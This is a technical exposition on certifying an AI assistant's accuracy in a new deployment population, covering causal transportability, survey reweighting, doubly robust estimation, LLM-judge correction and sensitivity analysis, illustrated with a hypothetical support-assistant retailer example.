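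Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016) note in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* that the method is valid only if the analyst accounts for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. They find this hard to justify outside special cases, such as a study that draws its participants from a known list with selection probabilities fixed in advance. A deployer can sometimes arrange this by sampling validation prompts from its own log at known rates, but it then has to pay for the labels.

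### Huitfeldt's objection and Cinelli and Pearl's reply

Huitfeldt and colleagues also argue that selection diagrams discard useful information. If a trial found that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease, most people would expect it to have no effect in other countries either. But other countries have different diets and rates of heart disease, and nobody has measured all the causes, so an analyst using a selection diagram has to draw an arrow from S to heart disease and conclude that the result does not transport.

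Their alternative assumes that the size of the effect is stable, whereas the diagram method requires the outcomes themselves to be stable within groups. The analyst then has to account only for variables that change how people respond to treatment, which is usually a much shorter list. In one of their examples, codeine's side effects may differ between Norway and Japan because the two populations carry different variants of a gene that governs how the body processes the drug. If the relative risk is the same for Norwegians and Japanese with the same variant, the analyst needs to adjust for the gene but not for the other causes of the same symptoms.

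*Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020) answers with an example borrowed from Huitfeldt. Los Angeles runs a trial of Russian roulette in which 1% of the control group and 17.5% of the players die. New York, where 5% die without the game, wants to know how many would die if everyone played. In a diagram with only the game and death, S points to death, and the trial result can't be transported to New York. Cinelli and Pearl add two nodes, one for bad luck in the game and one for all other causes of death, and point S only at the other causes. They also specify that a person dies if the other causes kill them or if they play and have bad luck.

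The game therefore kills the same fraction of people who would otherwise survive in both cities. In Los Angeles that fraction is (17.5 − 1)/99, or one in six, as expected for a revolver with six chambers. New York's death rate would be 5% + 95%/6, or 20.8%. Assuming a constant risk ratio would have given 87.5%, so it isn't safe to assume the effect is stable until the analyst has said which measure of effect is stable and why.

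The reply partly accepts the criticism, since the answer depends on an equation for how the causes combine, which an ordinary selection diagram does not contain. It also shows that an explicit model can still bound New York's death rate between 16.8% and 20.8% if the game might save some people. A second trial would make the assumption testable. If Chicago found 10% deaths without the game and 25% with it, the one-in-six figure would hold there too. If Chicago's baseline were 5%, the equations would require a negative probability, so at least one assumption would have to be false.

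Cinelli and Pearl also try the method on real trials of vitamin A for children in Indonesia. From a trial in Aceh and the survival rate without supplements in West Java, 95.4%, they predict 96.7% survival with supplements in West Java. The actual figure was 96.8%. The close match is encouraging but not a severe test, because the 95% interval, 95.6% to 97.5%, is wide compared with an effect of 1.4 points. They warn that the argument fails if many children die of causes that vitamin A does not affect.

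For a certificate, the exchange matters mainly when the claim is about an improvement. Suppose a developer finds that an extra checking step corrects a third of the assistant's wrong answers without making any right ones wrong. A retailer that has measured an 18% error rate without the step could predict 12% with it, without knowing why its error rate is higher than the developer's. The prediction holds only if the step works equally well on the retailer's errors, which is questionable if many of them are in Polish. It also requires a labelled baseline from the retailer. A deployer seeking its first certificate has no such baseline, so it can't use Huitfeldt and colleagues' shorter list of variables.

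*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) applies similar reasoning to medical markers and finds that the choice of metric also matters. In its example, a marker's positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who develop the disease, is 75% in one population and 80% in another where all the causes of disease are more common. Assuming that the predictive value carries over to the second population gives an estimate of 75%, while assuming that sensitivity and specificity carry over, the usual practice for diagnostic tests, gives 85%. Both estimates are wrong because none of these metrics is a fixed property of the marker. A deployer certifying a filter for harmful prompts would face the same choice, and should name the metric it expects to stay constant and the causes it expects to stay the same.

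### Chains of claims

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, also questions how much of an AI evaluation argument the theory covers. He credits causal transportability with stronger formal results than his own framework but considers it narrower, because it settles only whether a causal relation carries over from one population to another. Arguments from benchmarks usually have more steps: from a test score to a capability, from a base model to a product, from the product's drafts to staff-reviewed work, and from that work to consequences for clients. Reynolds calls each step a projection and uses "projectibility" to mean whether the evidence warrants it.

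Reynolds's central point is that a conclusion drawn from two well-supported findings may not itself be well supported. Suppose the retailer accepts the forecast of 84.8% accuracy, and has a separate study in which its staff caught 80% of the errors in drafts from an older assistant. It can't safely multiply the 15.2% error rate by the 20% that staff missed and promise customers an error rate of 3%, because the new assistant's errors may be more fluent and harder to spot. Staff may then miss far more of them, even though both original findings were correct. He proposes checking whether the findings being combined concern the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period.

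A selection diagram can represent this gap if the retailer adds a node for staff review between the answer and the outcome, and a selection node for the change of assistant. But the theory doesn't give an analyst a reason to look for the gap, and one who takes "error" to mean the same thing in both studies will draw a diagram without it. Reynolds says the formal requirements should take precedence over his audit wherever the claim is causal, so the two approaches are compatible. Transportability covers the single step needed to certify the accuracy of the assistant's answers, but a promise about what customers finally receive also needs evidence for the later steps.

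## Reweighting validation results to a new population

The retailer's forecast of 84.8% is an average of the developer's accuracy figures for each category, weighted by that category's share of the retailer's prompts. Survey statisticians routinely use the same kind of weighting because respondents rarely resemble the population being studied. A pollster who reaches too many pensioners gives each pensioner's answer less weight and each young person's more. The method depends on conditional transportability, meaning that within each category the assistant is as accurate for the retailer's customers as it was in validation. Even if that holds, the retailer needs to know how precise the forecast is and what to do when four categories are too few.

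### Survey weights

In post-stratification, the analyst sorts a sample into groups after collecting it, then gives each member of a group a weight equal to the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. This is the importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), or how common an input is in Q relative to P. A billing prompt gets a weight of 20%/50%, or 0.4, and a non-English prompt gets 30%/5%, or 6. Averaging the 2,000 verdicts with these weights gives 84.8% again, because the weighted average is the transport formula written out prompt by prompt.

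*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses post-stratification to correct for questions lost in filtering. The researchers rewrote a benchmark's questions in different writing styles and removed rewrites that failed a check that they still followed from the original. The failure rate varied with difficulty, so the remaining questions could include too many easy ones. The researchers therefore grouped the questions by how well all the tested models did on them, then weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark.

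Sometimes the analyst knows exactly why a sample is unbalanced, because someone chose the sampling rates. If a developer grades every conversation that a filter flags and one in fifty of the rest, each graded conversation from the rest stands for fifty, so it gets an inverse-probability weight of 50. These weights are less reliable when people select themselves into the sample, because the analyst then has to estimate the probabilities. Large surveys often combine several adjustments. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) uses the US health survey NHANES, whose weights are adjusted for deliberate oversampling of some groups and for nonresponse, then post-stratified.

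Analysts use raking when they know several totals but not how they combine. Suppose the retailer knows that 30% of its messages are non-English and that 50% come from new customers, but the figures come from separate systems, so it can't tell how many non-English messages come from new customers. Raking scales the weights of the validation prompts so that the language shares match. It then rescales them to match the shares of new and returning customers, which disturbs the language shares a little, so it repeats the two steps until both sets of shares match.

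The result can still be wrong. Suppose new customers sent 60 of the developer's 100 non-English prompts, and the assistant got 60% of those right, compared with 85% of the non-English prompts from returning customers. If new customers also sent 600 of the 1,900 English prompts, raking estimates that they send about 70% of the retailer's non-English messages, which gives an estimated non-English accuracy of 67.6%. But the retailer could have the same two totals if new customers sent all of its non-English messages, and accuracy would then be 60%. Raking assumes that the association between language and being new is the same at the retailer as in the validation set, and the retailer can't check this from its totals.

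*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) applies calibration weighting, the family of methods that includes raking, to models that predict values across a map. It matches the validation tasks to the deployment tasks on a few separate summaries, and describes this as a more stable approximation to full importance weighting. This trade-off seems reasonable when the joint table would have many nearly empty cells, as long as the deployer states which combinations it has not matched.

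### The interval around 84.8%

Unequal weights cost precision, because a few heavily weighted cases come to decide the result. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision, is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

For the retailer, the weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to about 4,893, so the effective sample size is 4,000,000/4,893, or about 817. Nearly all of the reduction in sample size comes from the non-English prompts, which contribute 3,600 of the 4,893.

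Kish's formula uses only the weights. To calculate a confidence interval, the retailer also needs the sampling error of each category's accuracy. If a_k is the accuracy in category k, n_k is the number of validation prompts in that category, and q_k is the category's share of the retailer's prompts, the variance of the forecast is Σ q_k² × a_k(1 − a_k)/n_k.

| Kind of prompt | Validation prompts | Weight of each | Combined weight | Share of the forecast's variance |
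|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 1% |
| Technical | 600 | 1 | 600 | 5% |
| Complaints | 300 | 1.33 | 400 | 8% |
| Non-English | 100 | 6 | 600 | 86% |

The standard error is 1.48 points, which gives a 95% interval of 81.9% to 87.7%, or 2.9 points either way. The developer's own 91.9% has a margin of about 1.2 points. An effective sample size of 817 would give the retailer a margin of 2.5 points, but the correct margin of 2.9 is equivalent to having about 590 equally weighted prompts. Kish's formula overstates the effective sample size here because the prompts with the largest weights also have the noisiest outcomes. Measured accuracy varies much more from sample to sample in a category with 70% accuracy than in one with 96%.

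Most of the interval's width comes from the 100 non-English prompts. Labelling another 1,000 billing prompts would shrink the margin of error by less than a hundredth of a point, while labelling another 200 non-English prompts would reduce it from 2.9 points to 1.9.

Estimating the retailer's shares from a random sample of 1,000 messages in its log increases the margin of error only to about 3.0 points, and a sample of 100 increases it to about 3.5. The fall from the validation result matters most for a certificate, and it is 7.1 points, with an interval of 4.8 to 9.3. Even the low end is well outside a two-point equivalence margin, so if conditional transportability holds, the retailer can reject the claim of a match without labelling any messages.

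### Weights from a classifier

A retailer that wants to account for language, product, message length and customer history together would soon run out of validation prompts in most cells of the table. Steingrimsson and colleagues show how to do without the table. They write the transport formula for any measure of loss and any set of features:

R_Q = E_Q[ E_P( loss | X ) ],

where the loss is any score for how wrong an output is, such as 1 for an incorrect answer and 0 for a correct one. The inner average is the expected loss for inputs with features X, which the developer's labelled data can estimate. The outer average runs over the deployment inputs and needs no labels. The same quantity is also the average of w(X) × loss over the validation data.

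Estimating q(x) and p(x) separately is hard when X has many features, but the analyst only needs their ratio, which a classifier can provide. The analyst pools the validation and deployment inputs and trains a classifier to predict which set each input came from. If the classifier assigns an input probability s(x) of coming from the validation set, the inverse odds (1 − s(x))/s(x) are proportional to q(x)/p(x).

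The four categories show why this works. Suppose the analyst pools the developer's 2,000 validation prompts with 1,000 from the retailer. The pool has 100 non-English prompts from validation and 300 from the retailer, so the odds that a non-English prompt came from the retailer are 300/100, or 3. It has 1,000 billing prompts from validation and 200 from the retailer, so the odds for those are 0.2. Multiplying both odds by 2,000/1,000 to correct for the different sample sizes gives 6 and 0.4, the same weights as before. With more features, some combinations of feature values would contain one prompt or none, and a classifier smooths across such combinations.

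*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) applies this reweighting to sound recordings. It trains a logistic regression to distinguish a deployment pool from the labelled subset, using embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents each clip. The same procedure can be run on text, but its weights can only correct for differences that the embedding preserves.

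Reweighting doesn't require the model under test to be correctly specified, meaning that it contains the true relation between inputs and outcomes. This matters for language models, because nobody could claim that one is correctly specified. The weights only change how much each kind of input counts, and the loss on an input is measured from the model's actual output, whether the model is good or bad. Steingrimsson and colleagues checked this in a simulation by fitting a straight line to data that followed a curve. The line's true average squared error in the target population was 66.3. Over 10,000 runs, the unweighted validation estimate averaged 34.5 and the weighted one averaged 66.3. The classifier that produced the weights was correctly specified, which favored the method.

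The weights can also use features that the model never sees, such as the type of buyer, if both companies record them.

### Choosing what to weight on

The features worth weighting on are prediction error modifiers, which are features with which a model's average error varies. Whether a feature is a modifier depends on the model and the loss. For example, the correctness of an assistant's answers might vary with message length while their politeness does not. An update to the assistant could also remove one modifier and create another, so a list of modifiers from last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

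Weighting on a feature that isn't a modifier reduces the effective sample size without improving the forecast. Suppose 40% of the retailer's messages arrive at night, compared with 10% of the validation prompts, and the hour is unrelated to accuracy and to the kind of prompt. Including the hour in the weighting multiplies the weight of every night-time prompt by 4 and of every other prompt by two thirds. The expected forecast stays at 84.8%, but the effective sample size halves, from about 817 to 409.

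A deployer probably does better to choose features based on what it knows about how the system fails than to test each one for an association with error in the validation data and drop those that show none. Such testing is risky for the categories that matter most. With 100 non-English prompts, it would usually miss a ten-point difference in accuracy between two halves of the category, so finding no association there is weak evidence that none exists. After choosing the features, the deployer can report how the forecast changes when it adds or drops the doubtful ones.

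### Inputs that validation never included

Overlap fails when some kind of input has q(x) > 0 but p(x) = 0. Suppose a tenth of the retailer's messages include a photograph, and the developer tested no messages with photographs. Their importance weight would be 10% divided by zero. In practice the software never does that division, because no validation prompt includes a photograph. Its average covers only the other 90% of messages, but it reports the result as if it applied to all of them.

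If the assistant gets 84.8% of the other messages right, its overall accuracy is between 76.3%, if it fails on every photograph, and 86.3%, if it never fails on one. Validation can't narrow that range. A statistical model of the loss could give a single estimate for photographs, but only by extrapolating from messages without them. The honest options are to publish the range, to label some messages that contain photographs, or to exclude those messages from the population the certificate covers and route them elsewhere.

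Another evaluation may cover the missing inputs. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024) combine several studies of the same model in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*. Their method requires each kind of target input to appear in at least one study. They also give weighted versions of measures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model catches. For a filter on harmful prompts, weighted sensitivity is the total weight of the harmful prompts it flagged divided by the total weight of all harmful prompts.

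Even when two populations overlap, the overlap can be too small for reweighting to be useful. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The average embedding similarity was 0.19 among benchmark prompts but only 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Reweighting the benchmarks to resemble ordinary use would probably put most of the weight on the few prompts that look ordinary. Kaur adds that the benchmarks could still be close to real attack traffic, which the comparison did not measure. The weak overlap therefore weakens claims about everyday users more than claims about attackers.

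### The doubly robust estimator

The two ways of writing R_Q lead to two estimators. An analyst can model the chance of an error from the features and average the predictions over the deployment inputs, or can weight the validation errors. Each fails if its own model is wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both models:

estimate = (1/n_Q) Σ_Q h(x) + (1/n_P) Σ_P w(x) × [loss − h(x)].

Here h(x) is the predicted loss on an input, and the sums run over the n_Q deployment inputs and the n_P validation inputs. The left-hand term is the average predicted loss for the retailer's customers. The right-hand term measures how far the predictions were off on the validation prompts, where the true verdicts are available. Weighting these errors makes them representative of the retailer's mix, and adding them corrects the predicted average.

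Suppose the retailer's weights are correct but its loss model predicts an 8.15% error rate, the validation average, for every prompt. The left-hand term is then 8.15%. The weighted mistakes average 7.05% because the model badly underestimates errors on non-English prompts, so the sum is the correct 15.2%. Now suppose the loss model is right about every category but the weights all equal 1. The left-hand term is 15.2% and the mistakes average zero within each category, so the sum is again correct. If both the loss model and the weights are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 8.15% plus zero, which gives the retailer the developer's 91.9% accuracy figure again.

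The bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate. Analysts can therefore use flexible machine-learning models for both parts, even though such models converge too slowly for an estimator that uses only one of them to give valid intervals. They normally fit the two models on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that neither model makes predictions for the cases used to fit it.

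Morrison and colleagues tested the estimator in simulations where the unweighted validation figure was 12% too low. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased when either the weighting model or the loss model was right, and biased when both were wrong. With flexible models for both, its bias was about 1%. They then used data on 25,825 participants in a US screening trial to estimate how well a lung cancer prediction model would perform for all US adults eligible for screening. NHANES provided the features of 189 such adults but not their later diagnoses. The doubly robust estimate of the model's Brier score, an average squared error for predicted probabilities, was 0.049 with a standard error of 0.0067. Weighting alone gave 0.052 with a standard error of 0.0075. The loss model alone gave 0.049 with the smallest standard error, 0.0049, so protecting against a wrong loss model made the estimate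 less precise.

The doubly robust estimator is robust to errors in either of its two fitted models, but not to a failure of conditional transportability or overlap, because each half of its formula assumes that both conditions hold. If marketplace buyers get worse answers to the same questions and nobody records who they are, the doubly robust estimate will be wrong in the same way as the simple weighted one.

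Some validation data may also lack labels. A developer may have verdicts only for conversations that customers complained about or that staff chose to review. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both missing labels and covariate shift by multiplying q(x)/p(x), which adjusts for the change of population, by one over the chance that someone labelled the case. If staff review a quarter of the technical conversations, this second weight is four for each reviewed one. On hospital records, their estimator tracked the true target error more closely than methods that corrected only one of the problems. They assume that whether a case gets a label does not depend on the outcome once the features are known, and they acknowledge that neither this assumption nor covariate shift is directly testable from the data. The assumption looks implausible for complaints,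 since customers complain because the answer was wrong.

### Ratings of language-model outputs

In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to ratings of chatbot replies. They want the average rating that a target population of people would give to a target population of conversations, but the available human ratings come from different people and conversations, and some raters drop out. They also have a language model rate every reply while playing a person with given characteristics, which they call a persona rating.

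A persona rating never stands in for a human one. It serves as an extra feature for predicting human ratings, and the weighted correction then removes whatever bias remains. The weights combine the change of population with the chance that a rater finished. The usual approach estimates these separately and divides one by the other, which gives wild values when the chance of finishing is small. Guerdan and colleagues instead fit the combined weight β in one step, choosing it to minimise

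(average of β² over the completed ratings in the source, counting missing ones as zero) − 2 × (average of β over the target).

The true weight minimises this expression, which can be computed without dividing by an estimated probability. For text, the method compresses an embedding of each prompt and its reply to 15 numbers before fitting the weights.

They tested the method in three settings. The first was fully synthetic. The second used 1,000 real conversations from the PRISM dataset, with GPT-5's ratings of helpfulness in place of human ones. Its source conversations came from users who had been steered towards controversial topics, and its target conversations came from users with no such guidance. The third, DICES, used real people's ratings of how harmful conversations were. Its source conversations involved a single type of harm and its target conversations several. In PRISM and DICES,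 the target raters also followed US census shares, while the source raters did not. The researchers varied the size of the shift, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true target average.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
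| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Predicted human ratings alone | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weight parts fitted separately | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weight fitted in one step | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ and RePPI also combine machine and human ratings, but they assume that the human ratings are a random sample from the target population. Their failures show that intervals can be badly misleading when that assumption is false.

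On PRISM's scale of 1 to 100, weighting alone missed by 25 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for the plain average it was supposed to improve. This may be partly because this version divides by the number of ratings instead of the total weight, so weights that add up to too much or too little distort the result. A deployer who reweights text using only a classifier could see similarly large errors.

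In DICES, the most realistic setting and the only one in which people supplied the true ratings, even the best version's intervals missed the true value about one time in seven instead of one in twenty. On both PRISM and DICES, this version reached its stated coverage only when the persona ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 or more with the ratings treated as true. Among the actual judges in the study's DICES tests, GPT-5 reached 0.43 and GPT-4o Mini 0.23, although several judges gave coverage comparable to that of artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6. Coverage also declined as the shift grew. Guerdan and colleagues assume that a given kind of rater would rate a given reply the same way in both populations, and they leave violations of this assumption to future work.

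The retailer could copy the design without new human labels. It would run the pinned assistant on its own log, have a judge model score the answers, and use the developer's human verdicts to correct the judge. The judge's scores would probably make the forecast more precise, but the forecast would still depend on the assumption about human verdicts.

### Benchmark scores weighted by use

Public benchmarks raise the same problem, because their builders chose the mix of questions. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) proposes replacing a benchmark's weights with each domain's share of use, taken from usage logs, so that the score becomes Σ (domain's share of use) × (score in that domain). He applies the idea to several benchmarks, including MMLU, a test in 57 subjects. For HELM, which covers many scenarios, he suggests also weighting by how serious errors are.

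Gans argues that unweighted scores tend to be too optimistic. He gives the example of a bridge with a safe 2-metre span and a dangerous 8-metre one. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long one, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. In his baseline model, this effect doubles the average error users experience, compared with a benchmark that counts each region once. The argument holds only when the regions people use most are the least reliable, which isn't always so. Counting the support assistant's four categories equally gives 85.8%, which is too low for the developer's own mix and slightly too high for the retailer's.

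New weights can also change which model scores higher. Suppose a rival assistant scores 98% on billing, 94% on technical questions, 87% on complaints and 60% on non-English prompts. It beats the original assistant 93.3% to 91.9% on the developer's mix but loses 83.2% to 84.8% on the retailer's. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give a condition that rules out such a reversal. They place questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measure how far, on average, the benchmark's questions would have to move along it to match the target mix. If the gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the benchmark can misstate that gap by at most L times this distance, so a larger lead on the target mix can't reverse on the benchmark.

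Ten of the 25 benchmarks studied were at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulty. An even spread is the study's default when the target is unknown, so this result doesn't show that the benchmarks mismatch any particular deployment. Some ranges of difficulty also had no questions, and reweighting can't fill those gaps.

Milder changes in the weights may leave a ranking intact. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored models on MMLU with all subjects weighted equally, with subjects weighted by their number of questions, and with 23 scientific and quantitative subjects counted double. The scores changed but the ranking stayed the same, with Llama-3-70B leading Mixtral-8x7B by 9.8, 10.7 and 10.5 points, respectively. None of the three weightings came from actual use, and reversing a lead of about ten points would take a large change in the weights.

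*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* describes a way to recover some of the precision that weighting loses. The method collects auxiliary signals, such as a judge's scores, on every benchmark item. It uses only how each signal departs from its own average, so a judge that is too generous overall doesn't bias the result. In tests on eight benchmarks, this cut the mean squared error to less than a fifth of what the labels alone gave. But those tests concerned accuracy at different difficulty levels, school grades or question lengths. The deployment-weighted version exists only as theory, which assumes that the importance weights are known and bounded. A retailer that gets its weights from a classifier has no guarantee that they meet either condition.

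Someone also has to choose the mix. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines four tasks into a weighted total and describes its weights as "not uniquely correct". Weighting also can't repair a faulty test. In that study's original version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correct answer to every selected question was option A, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%.

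### What to publish with a reweighted result

A reader of a certificate can't judge a reweighted figure without seeing the weights. The deployer should report the largest weight, because it shows how far a single verdict can move the forecast. At the retailer, the largest weight is 6 out of a total of 2,000, so changing the verdict on one non-English answer moves the forecast by 0.3 percentage points. A classifier can easily give one odd prompt a weight of 100, and changing the verdict on that prompt's answer would move the forecast by 5 percentage points.

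Analysts often cap large weights, which makes the forecast more stable but biases it towards the validation mix. If the retailer caps its weights at 3, the effective sample size rises from 817 to about 1,318, and the forecast rises from 84.8% to 87.4%. The forecast then looks more precise but is 2.6 points too high. A certificate should give the largest weight, the effective sample size and the forecast, each before and after any cap.

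A high effective sample size can also mean that the weights don't capture the shift. A classifier that can't detect language would give every prompt a weight near 1, so the effective sample size would be near 2,000 and the forecast would stay near 91.9%. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which reweights logged advertising data with a classifier, treats effective sample size as a sign of overlap only if the recorded features preserve the differences between the populations and the classifier's probabilities are reliable.

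Checking balance after weighting can catch this. The deployer compares the weighted validation prompts with its own inputs, feature by feature. Post-stratification automatically matches the features used for the weights, so the informative comparisons are on features left out, such as message length, product line or the particular language, and on combinations of features.

Suppose the retailer finds that Polish makes up 25% of its messages but only 3% of the reweighted validation prompts. That 3% comes from 10 prompts. Adding Polish as its own category raises its share to 25%, but each of those 10 prompts then has a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls from 817 to about 150. A quarter of the forecast would depend on 10 verdicts, so the retailer would do better to label some of its own Polish messages.

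## What unlabelled inputs cannot show

The forecast of 84.8% depends on conditional transportability. The retailer cannot confirm that assumption with any test of its log, however long the log is.

### Two retailers with the same log

Two hypothetical retailers, A and B, receive exactly the same messages from their customers. Marketplace buyers, whom neither retailer can identify, send 4% of the billing messages at A and 40% at B. With the accuracies assumed earlier, the assistant gets 84.8% of messages right at A and 81.2% at B. Each retailer asks for a certificate that accuracy is at least 83%, but the assistant meets that threshold only at A.

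Call the certifier's evidence D. It consists of the developer's labelled prompts and the retailer's unlabelled messages. The probability of getting any particular D depends on p(x), r_P(x) and q(x), which are the same for both retailers. They differ only in r_Q(x), which has no influence on D. Any rule that turns D into a decision therefore approves both retailers equally often:

Pr(certify | A) = Pr(certify | B).

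The left side is the chance of a correct certificate and the right side is the chance of a false one. A rule that wrongly certifies B at most 5% of the time will also certify A at most 5% of the time, so the certifier could do equally well by ignoring the data and approving one applicant in twenty at random.

This argument would hold even if the certifier knew p(x), q(x) and r_P(x) exactly, so larger samples would not help. Adding quantities computed from the inputs would not help either. The pinned assistant gives the same answers to the same messages, so its answers, its stated confidence and a second model's assessment of those answers also have the same distribution at A and B. The certifier needs either evidence that depends on the outcomes, such as a reviewer's verdict, or a reason from outside the data to think that B's situation doesn't arise.

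### The impossibility results for domain adaptation

Machine-learning theorists met the same obstacle in domain adaptation, where a classifier is trained on labelled data from one population for use in another that has only unlabelled data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied three assumptions that might guarantee success: covariate shift, similar inputs in the two populations, and a single classifier in the family being trained that has low error in both. They proved that no learning algorithm, at any sample size, is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

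This result is stronger than the argument about A and B in one respect, because it applies even when the covariate shift assumption holds. One construction places closely spaced points along a line. The training population contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target population contains only the even-numbered ones. The points are so close together that any interval contains almost the same share of each population. Covariate shift only requires that inputs found in both populations have the same labels. These populations have no inputs in common, so the even points could all be 0 or all be 1. Any classifier's error rates under these two labellings add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% under one of them. A certifier checking a fixed model has the same problem, because a model with a 15% error rate under one labelling has an 85% error rate under the other.

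The populations in this example don't overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving every missing point a tiny probability would restore overlap without changing the result. Similarly, customers writing free text rarely repeat a validation prompt word for word, so the covariate shift assumption on the full text mostly concerns inputs nobody has tested. The retailer also has to assume that similar prompts have similar outcomes, which it does implicitly when it sorts prompts into four categories.

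Another pair of their examples, about reweighting, also applies to validation. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. A classifier that outputs 1 below 0.85 and 0 above it has a validation error of 5%. If every deployment input lies above 0.95, reweighting gives a forecast of 100% error, which is right if the labels there are still 1. If they have changed to 0, the classifier makes no mistakes, and the unweighted forecast of 5% is closer. The certifier would have the same data in both cases.

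These are worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. Success is guaranteed if the inputs are similar and some classifier does well in both populations, but checking for such a classifier requires labels from the target. This problem is common. In *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) tabulate the field's error bounds and mark most of them as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

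Unlabelled data is useful under strong enough assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even then, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, but that in some settings most of them can be unlabelled. Similarly, the retailer's log supplied the mix for the 84.8% forecast.

### Sensitivity analysis with an exponential tilt

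If the retailer can't test the assumption, it can at least calculate how much the forecast depends on it. Steingrimsson and colleagues do this with an exponential tilt, which describes every departure from conditional transportability with one number, η. For a yes-or-no outcome the model is

odds of the outcome in Q, given x = e^η × odds of the outcome in P, given x.

Conditional transportability is the case η = 0. For the assistant, the outcome is a correct answer, so a negative η means that the retailer's customers get correct answers less often than in validation for the same kind of prompt. At η = −0.5, the odds of a correct answer are about 39% lower in every category.

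| Kind of prompt | Share at the retailer | Accuracy in validation | Accuracy at η = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 20% | 96% | 93.6% |
| Technical | 30% | 92% | 87.5% |
| Complaints | 20% | 85% | 77.5% |
| Non-English | 30% | 70% | 58.6% |
| Retailer's mix | 100% | 84.8% | 78.0% |

A tilt of −0.5 therefore lowers the forecast by nearly seven points, about as much as the change in mix did, and a tilt of +0.5 raises it to 89.9%. The 95% interval of 81.9% to 87.7% contains neither forecast because it accounts only for sampling error, with η assumed to be exactly zero.

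The hard part is deciding which values of η are plausible. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge of how common the outcome is in the target population. For any guess at that rate, the analyst can solve for the η that makes the average tilted prediction over the target's inputs equal the guess. A low guess and a high guess give the ends of the plausible range for η.

Their application uses the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, a trial of heart surgery that also followed eligible patients who had declined randomisation. They fitted a model of death within ten years to half of the non-randomised patients. They then estimated its performance for trial participants who had surgery, using those participants' features but not their outcomes. Ten-year mortality among the non-randomised patients was 18.6%, so they considered rates from half to double that (9.3% to 37.2%). This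 gave values of η from −0.95 to 1.25, and the estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Lower scores are better, and giving every patient a 50% chance of dying scores 0.25. The model could therefore be fairly useful or worse than a constant guess, even though the two groups of patients look similar on most recorded features.

This way of choosing the range works when the outcome's frequency and the model's performance are different quantities. For example, a hospital may know its death rate without knowing how well a model predicts deaths. For the support assistant, the outcome is correctness, so a retailer that knew how common it was would already know the accuracy it wanted to certify. The retailer therefore has to choose its range another way, perhaps from how much accuracy within each category has varied among the developer's other customers.

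The retailer could also work backwards from the accuracy it needs. If it needs 80%, the forecast falls to that level at η of about −0.37, where the odds of a correct answer are 31% lower in every category. The retailer can then ask whether anything it knows about its customers could plausibly cause a difference that large.

Using a single η for every category is a strong assumption, because real differences may affect only one. The 14-day refund window, which lowers billing accuracy from 96% to 80%, corresponds to a tilt of −1.8 for billing and zero for the other categories. It reduces overall accuracy to 81.6%, the same as a tilt of −0.25 in every category. A retailer that considered only small uniform tilts could get a reasonable range for overall accuracy but badly underestimate the drop in billing accuracy.

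The tilt also weakens the double robustness described in the previous section. For yes-or-no outcomes, Steingrimsson and colleagues' main estimator needs a correct outcome model even if the weights are correct. An alternative version restores double robustness but requires a simpler parametric model for the weights.

### Labelling a random sample

The more direct response is to grade some of the retailer's own answers. If it draws n messages at random, runs the pinned assistant on them and has reviewers judge the answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy. For a margin of three points near 85% accuracy,

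n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 540.

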